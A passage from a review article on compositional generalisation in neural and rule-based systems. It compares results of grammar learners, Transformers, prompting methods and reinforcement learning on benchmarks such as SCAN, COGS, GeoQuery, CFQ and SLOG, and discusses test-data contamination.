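$C_N$ and $C_T$ count the variables and ordinary symbols in all the rules, and $l_N$ and $l_T$ are the weights on these counts. $Z_{x,*}$ is the set of ways the grammar can translate the input $x$, and $Z_{x,y}$ contains those that give the correct output $y$. If half of the possible translations are correct, the example adds one bit.

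If the training data contain "walk twice", "run twice", "look twice" and "jump twice", memorising them takes four rules of four symbols each, 16 in total. When the grammar already translates the single verbs, the rule x twice → X X covers all four with four symbols. NSR's preference for short programs also favours general rules over memorisation. On GeoQuery, NQG learned rules such as "names of x" → x, and a rule that translates "x have y running through them" as the places in x that y crosses.

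A neural network chooses among the translations when the grammar allows several. NQG gives no answer if the grammar allows none, so Shaw and colleagues also tested a combination that falls back on T5, a pretrained Transformer. They divided GeoQuery in several ways, including by query length and with TMCD splits. TMCD splits are a version of MCD splits that counts combinations only in the output, because no known grammar generated the questions.

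| System | SCAN Length | SCAN MCD | GeoQuery standard | GeoQuery length | GeoQuery TMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 20.3% | 2.0% | 62.1% | 9.3% | 32.3% |
| T5-Base | 14.4% | 15.4% | 92.9% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| NQG | 100% | 100% | 76.8% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| NQG with T5-Base | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% |

A system's rank on SCAN poorly predicted its rank on GeoQuery. CGPS beat T5 on SCAN's Length split but got less than a quarter of T5's score on GeoQuery's Length split. NQG solved every SCAN split it was tested on but scored below 42% on both of the harder GeoQuery splits.

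On GeoQuery's TMCD split, NQG answered only 43.7% of the questions but got 94.1% of those right. On the length split, it answered 43.3% and got 86.4% of those right. Its rules usually fail because they don't match a question's wording. For example, "towns" and "cities" need separate rules even when they mean the same thing. The amount of data may also contribute. These splits have only 440 training examples, far fewer than SCAN's, so comparing the two datasets does not isolate the effect of natural wording.

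On Spider, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries, NQG scored between 0% and 1.3%. Shaw and colleagues attribute the low scores to SQL's syntax, which often spreads the translation of one phrase over separate parts of the query. Most of the rules NQG learned only inserted names into fixed patterns. An unsuitable output language can therefore make a rule learner fail as badly as varied English can.

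Shaw and colleagues did not run LANE or NeSS on these datasets. NeSS's code was not yet public, LANE's was specific to SCAN, and neither method had been shown to scale to data of this kind.

### Rules that language models write

A language model has learned many ways to phrase a question, so it could propose the rules itself. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, tested whether models find compact rules, though on an artificial task. The input is four letters, each with two possible values, and the output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter controls four of the cells. The model receives all 16 input-output pairs and must write a Python program that reproduces them.

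The researchers measured how much each program stores. An ideal program has one entry for each of the eight letter values, linking it to four cells. Each entry counts as five units, one for the letter and four for the cells, so the program stores 40 units. A program that lists all 16 examples in full stores 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 units. The table gives averages over 30 versions of the task for two of the 11 models.

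| Cells that each letter controls | o3-mini: units | o3-mini: wrong outputs | GPT-4o: units | GPT-4o: wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A row | 46.7 | 0.3 of 16 | 46.7 | 15.7 of 16 |
| A square block | 150.9 | 0.5 of 16 | 51.8 | 15.9 of 16 |
| A column | 243.5 | 0.1 of 16 | 90.6 | 15.9 of 16 |
| Four random cells | 318.1 | 0.1 of 16 | 111.3 | 15.9 of 16 |

With the row arrangement, o3-mini found nearly ideal rules. With random cells, it stored almost the entire dataset, the program equivalent of a degenerate trace. Its outputs were equally accurate in both cases, so testing outputs alone would not have revealed the difference. GPT-4o wrote compact programs that were almost always wrong. The ideal rules are equally short in all four arrangements, which means the models depended heavily on a familiar layout.

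These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The task also has no unseen inputs, because Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid combinations that might have appeared in a model's pretraining data. It therefore measures whether a model can find rules, not whether the rules generalise to natural language.

Rules can also be used to check what a language model has written. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes converting a model's text into derivations in Combinatory Categorial Grammar, the linguistic theory that inspired NeSS's categories. The theory gives each word a type that specifies what it can combine with. The derivation would expose faulty structure, and a second step would compare the content with outside sources. The language model supplies only the sentences, while the rules come from linguists.

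Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point to existing systems in mathematics that use language models to propose proofs and proof checkers such as Lean to verify them. Nye and colleagues' synthesiser similarly tests each grammar it proposes against known examples, but open-ended text usually has no known correct output to test against.

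### Four kinds of generalisation

A model that learns rules can be tested on new pairings of familiar parts, longer inputs, deeper nesting or new constructions, and success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the others.

Tests on artificial languages give strong evidence that learned rules carry over to new combinations of familiar parts. NSR scored perfectly on PCFG SET, and LEAR's results on CFQ also support this, since only 2.2% of CFQ's test questions share a sentence pattern with any training question. The benefit on questions written by people is small so far. Adding NQG's rules to T5 raised accuracy on GeoQuery's TMCD split by 2.3 points.

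The same addition improved results by 13.1 points on GeoQuery's length split. T5 rarely produced outputs much longer than those in training, a limit the rules do not have. Length can still hurt performance when a model uses rules, as NSR's results on HINT show. LEAR's accuracy on CFQ also declined slowly with length, to an average of 86.3% for questions of 26 to 30 words.

Deeper nesting is harder to assess because it usually comes with greater length. PCFG SET's productivity test increases the number of functions, which can make an expression longer, deeper or both. COGS tests nesting more directly. Two of its 21 test patterns involve deeper nesting, and each pattern has 1,000 sentences. LEAR made about 480 errors in total, so even if all were in those two patterns, it translated at least 76% of the deeply nested sentences correctly. None of the GeoQuery splits isolates nesting, so these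 experiments don't show how well rule learners handle it in questions written by people.

A construction is strictly new if no training example demonstrates its rule, and none of these systems has been shown to infer such a rule. Even a familiar meaning can fall outside a system's rules. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Obama's brother", whose formal meaning combines "sibling" with "male". LEAR is designed for sentences in which each part of the meaning matches some stretch of the text, but "brother" expresses both parts in one word.

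*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues more broadly that symbolic rules are not sufficient for natural language because people often depart from them. On this view, a larger rule set would still leave gaps. NQG leaves many questions unanswered, which is consistent with this view but could also result from its small training set and restrictive grammar format. Marra and colleagues still treat it as a hypothesis that explicit rules help with unfamiliar combinations. The encouraging results they cite come from structured tasks, such as adding longer numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi with more disks.

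## Ordinary networks and language models on the same tests

Networks without explicit rules can do much better on these benchmarks than the early scores suggest, sometimes after only a change to the training data. SCAN's Jump split has only three verbs ("walk", "look" and "run") from which a network can learn how "jump" should combine with other words. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same rules. They did not enlarge the training set, so each verb had fewer commands. "Jump" still appeared only as a one-word command, and the test set stayed the same.

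Standard Transformers and LSTMs improved to nearly perfect scores as the number of verbs grew. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well after training on about 2,000 commands, compared with 13,200 in the original set. Lake and Baroni had found that the network's vector for "jump" was far from those of the other verbs. Patel and colleagues found that it moved closer as they added verbs, which would make the network more likely to treat "jump" like the other verbs.

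The original failure therefore came partly from SCAN's tiny vocabulary. Three verbs are weak evidence that all verbs combine with other words in the same way. But people generalise from equally few words on MiniSCAN, so networks still need more varied data than people do.

The extra verbs also have to occur in enough combinations. The networks struggled when 10% of the verbs had 500 composed commands each, 30% had ten and the rest had one. Word frequencies in ordinary text are also very uneven, so a large vocabulary does not guarantee that its words occur in enough combinations.

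In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 commands each and then on the original Jump training set. It generalised very poorly when the second stage updated all its weights, but nearly perfectly when they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the word vectors and the output layer. The frozen weights already handled "twice" and "around" for any verb, so the network only had to learn a suitable vector for "jump". Ordinary weights can thus act like a rule with an open slot, but further training on narrow data can destroy this ability.

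### Two problems in the Length split

A standard Transformer gives each word a code for its absolute position, such as 12th or 30th. If no training output has more than 22 actions, the network never learns what to do at position 30, and it tends to stop too early. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) replaced these codes with relative positions, which represent the distance between two words. They also tested a Universal Transformer, which uses the same weights in every layer, so an operation it learns in one layer is available in all the others.

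They trained these networks on SCAN with different limits on output length and tested them on all commands with outputs above the limit. The second column of the table, calculated from SCAN's grammar, gives the number of training commands that contain "around left thrice" or "around right thrice" after a verb other than "turn".

| Longest training output | Training commands with "around … thrice" | Transformer, absolute positions | Transformer, relative positions | Universal Transformer, relative positions |
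|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 24 actions | 8 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 25 actions | 200 | 19% | 31% | 71% |
| 26 actions | 712 | 29% | 61% | 100% |
| 27 actions | 1,160 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

With the original limit of 22, the networks with relative positions scored almost exactly 19.8%, the score a network would get if it failed only on commands with this phrase. At a limit of 24, the training set includes the phrase in eight commands, such as "jump around left thrice". A network that still failed on every longer command with the phrase would score 12.5%, which is also close to the actual result.

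The original Length score therefore combined two failures. One was in stopping at the right point, which relative positions largely solved. The other was a lack of systematicity, as the networks could not apply "thrice" to a phrase they had never seen it follow. NeSS had the same difficulty without its word categories. Once the training data contained several hundred examples of the combination, the Universal Transformer handled outputs of up to 48 actions after training on at most 26.

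The early COGS scores were also too low, mainly because training ended too soon. Kim and Linzen stopped training when the network no longer improved on ordinary validation sentences, but a Transformer gets nearly all of those right long before it stops improving on new combinations. Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code, and accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. Their best model reached 81%. They could not have found it from ordinary validation scores, because models that were good and bad at new combinations all scored about 100%. They used the test set to find the problem and recommend that future benchmarks provide a separate validation set of new combinations.

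### Splitting a command at answer time

Least-to-most prompting puts easy problems before hard ones when a language model answers a question, without changing its weights. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* applies the method to SCAN with two prompts. The first contains eight worked examples of how to split a command into simpler ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the split for "look around right thrice and walk twice":

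1. look right
2. look around right
3. look around right thrice
4. walk twice

The second prompt contains 14 examples of translating commands. The model first translates "look right". Its answer becomes part of the prompt for "look around right", and so on up to the full command. The model writes repetitions as multiplication, so "look around right thrice" becomes (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3. An ordinary program expands this into 24 actions.

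OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% on the Length split with least-to-most prompting. It scored 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same 14 translation examples and also spelled out intermediate steps, but did not split the command first. A weaker model, code-davinci-001, scored 60.7% with least-to-most prompting and 0% with chain of thought.

The researchers wrote the decompositions by hand and chose the 14 translations to cover everything SCAN commands can mean. The result shows that a language model can follow a procedure people wrote for it, but is much weaker evidence that the model would find that procedure in SCAN's training data. LANE, by contrast, has to learn from the data which phrases to translate first.

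The model also occasionally fails to follow the procedure. Of its 13 mistakes on the Length split, seven treated "after" as "and", and six misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around". In one of these, it multiplied by a total of 9 instead of 4 × 3 = 12. On another task, joining the last letters of a list of words, accuracy fell from 94% for four words to 74% for twelve. In most of the errors, the model dropped or duplicated a letter while joining them, which a program would not do.

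### Scale and coverage

In 2022, increasing model size alone did not appear to solve compositional generalisation. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. Larger models did better when given examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed them.

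Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with tasks whose parts they could control exactly. Each task combines up to $K$ of $M$ modules, and each module is a matrix of weights $\Theta_k$. The correct output for an input $x$ is

$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big),$$

where $z_k$ gives the strength of module $k$ and is 0 if the task does not use it, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and $\Omega$ is a final matrix that all tasks share. A standard feedforward network receives $x$ and a description of the task, and has to produce the output. The researchers trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others.

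The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with $K$, but the number of training tasks the network needed grew more slowly. Larger networks also generalised better, although they had more room to memorise. With 16 modules and three per task, the network's predictions explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the description was a list of the modules, a sentence or a few solved examples. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons proportional to $M$, while memorising every task would take exponentially many. They prove that such a network exists but leave open when gradient descent will find it.

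Two conditions on the training data were important. Every module must appear, and no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the rest. If the second condition fails, different sets of modules can produce identical training data, so no learner can tell from the data which set is correct. Even when both conditions held, a few rarely used modules reduced accuracy.

SCAN's Jump split does not meet the second condition, because "jump" never combines with anything in training. The training data do not determine what "jump twice" means, so a learner has to assume that "jump" behaves like other verbs. LANE builds in this assumption through its variables. Patel and colleagues instead added verbs to the training data, which let an ordinary network learn it.

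Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, similarly conclude that image models need diverse data, not just more data. Outside a laboratory, however, nobody has a list of the modules, so nobody can check how well a training set covers their combinations.

### Rewarding combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining or guessed what they do.

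In the first of two training stages, Llama 3.1 8B learned what each function does. It solved problems with the function's definition provided, and the researchers then trained it on its correct solutions with the definition removed. In the second stage, it practised problems like func_2(func_16(x)) and received a reward only for the correct final string. The test used combinations of functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

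| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | not stated |

Training on pairs of functions also helped with longer chains. The benefit carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, if the model had already learned the game's basic steps. The model had learned something reusable, but it was far from applying a rule exactly, and accuracy still fell quickly with length. An accuracy of 64% on pairs corresponds to about 80% per function, and independent errors at that rate would give 51% for three functions and 41% for four.

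Other studies also found that practising skills separately is not enough to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that training on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

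Researchers disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills if it has not already been trained on combined examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked only if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without them the model did not improve, though it could solve the individual problems. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two, which a model sometimes gets right by chance, while a model starting on chains of three or more would rarely earn a reward.

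Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, applied the approach to the standard benchmarks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on correct outputs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The figures below are for models trained with a reward that gives partial credit for the right symbols and the right pattern. The last column gives rule learners' scores from earlier experiments.

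| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement learning | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN Length | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 21.8% | 100% (LANE, NeSS and NSR) |
| COGS | 81.1% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 97.7% (LEAR) |
| CFQ, mean of three MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 90.9% (LEAR) |

A reward for exact answers alone did about as well, except on SCAN Length, where Llama reached only 18.5%. The gains on SCAN shrink when a model gets several attempts. With ten attempts per Length command, the fine-tuned model produced the correct output for 23.8% of commands and the model with reinforcement learning for 24.4%. On this test, the reward mostly made the model more likely to give correct outputs that it could already produce.

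That limit of about 24% is a little above the 19.8% of Length commands that do not contain "around … thrice". The models may have failed on the same missing combination as the networks with relative positions, but Fu and Liu do not report errors by phrase.

Yuan and colleagues found larger gains on problems that the original model almost never solved, even in many attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the same for a Transformer when the researchers knew all of its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model can do, but Fu and Liu's experiment on SCAN Length is not an example of this.

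### Language models in late 2026

The leading language models of late 2026 appear to have no published SCAN, COGS or SLOG scores. The models in Fu and Liu's study date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so their results do not show what the leading models would score. A 2022 model did so well on SCAN with a suitable prompt that a low score from a leading model today would be surprising.

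SLOG is a harder successor to COGS. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) explains that 18 of COGS's 21 test categories put new words into familiar structures, while all 17 of SLOG's categories test new structures, such as deeper nesting, phrases attached to a different part of the sentence, and new kinds of question. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) compares a new system with 2023 results for AM-Parser, which uses hand-written rules to combine meanings, and for two pretrained language models.

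| SLOG test | AM-Parser | Wei's system | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases nested 5–12 deep | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| "That" clauses nested 5–12 deep | 100% | 100% | 5.3% | 12.1% |
| Clauses nested in the middle of others, 5–12 deep | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Prepositional phrase attached to the subject | 57.6% | 0% | 0.8% | 28.9% |
| Question about the direct object of a verb like "give" | 29.4% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.6% |
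| All 17 categories | 70.8% | 67.3% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

The systems with explicit structure are far ahead on deep nesting, where the same step has to work repeatedly. They do worse when a sentence needs a step that never appeared in training. Wei's system failed every time a phrase modified the subject of the main verb, because such phrases came only after the verb in training. T5 did best on one kind of question, perhaps because its pretraining text contained many questions.

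A good part of the grammar in Wei's system is hand-written. Wei chose the 24 grammatical types that a small network predicts, including four specifically for SLOG's relative clauses and questions, and an ordinary parser then builds the final structure using fixed rules for combining types. Wei still describes the system as having no hand-written rules of composition, because the network learns how neighbouring words affect each other.

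The most relevant recent evidence about language models comes from tasks with very long inputs. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write that language models can solve superhuman tasks but are unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They studied harnesses, the programs around a model that supply its input and carry out its actions. In their main example, the recursive language model, the input stays in a file, and the model writes code that splits the input, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers.

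Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with GRPO on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and test inputs had 2 to 4 million. Without a harness, the model often earned higher rewards in training but improved less on long tasks. With the recursive harness, performance on long and short tasks rose roughly together. Longer tasks mostly required more calls of a familiar kind, much as a longer program requires more steps from NeSS but no new kinds of step.

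This extends least-to-most prompting by having the model learn how to split the problem instead of following decompositions that people wrote. It also weakens the contrast between language models and symbolic rules, because the model's code is an explicit procedure that a computer executes exactly. Individual calls to the model can still go wrong, and harnesses that allowed code but no further calls struggled when each piece of text needed interpretation.

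### Test data in pretraining

SCAN has been public since 2017 and COGS since 2020, so a language model may have read their examples, or papers that explain their rules. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 from scratch with and without the test data of four other benchmarks. Including the test data raised all four scores, and searching for matching word sequences, a common way to detect such leaks, did not work well. *Gaperon* (2025) also reports a large effect from deliberately adding test sets late in the training of its French-English models. Neither study included SCAN or COGS, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

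Removing the exact test examples from the training data would not solve this problem. Web text contains many sentences in which "hedgehog" is an object, a role that COGS's training set withholds, so a model trained on the web has already seen the word in that role even if it has never seen COGS. Invented functions like those of Yuan and colleagues avoid this, since the researchers know every combination the model was trained on. A score on freshly generated grammars of this kind would be better evidence about a current model than a perfect score on SCAN.

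### Are explicit rules needed?

Data efficiency is one argument for explicit rules. CPG needed at most 22 examples for SCAN or COGS. Least-to-most prompting also used only 22 for SCAN, but with a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text and code. In both cases, people who knew the grammar chose the examples. Rules have the clearest advantage when a system has no pretraining and its designers can describe in advance how symbols combine.

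Rules are also exact at any length, which matters most for long computations. NeSS made no mistakes on programs of 5,000 tokens, while the models of Yuan and colleagues lost more than half their accuracy when given three functions instead of two. But exact execution helps only if the system has parsed the input correctly, as NSR's errors on HINT show.

A third advantage is that people can inspect the rules. When CPG failed, its designers found the faulty rule and changed it. Wei traced all 5,539 of the system's errors on SLOG to two missing patterns, and the system got either every example right or every example wrong within each finer type of sentence. Redhardt and colleagues could read from a network's internal vectors which modules a task used, but not how the network combines them.

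The argument for scale and varied data is that they require little design for each task, whereas LEAR needs a new list of operations every time. Fu and Liu's Llama model scored 83.9% on the CFQ splits where an ordinary Transformer had scored 17.8%. The only part designed specifically for CFQ's grammar was a reward that recognised its symbols and patterns. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the improvement, though leaked test data could account for some.

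Varied data is an unreliable substitute for rules when people can't control the variety. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* reports that MLC became much less systematic after small changes to the mix of its training grammars. On SCAN's Length split, adding a few hundred commands with the missing combination helped the Universal Transformer more than adding thousands of others had, but choosing them required knowing SCAN's grammar.
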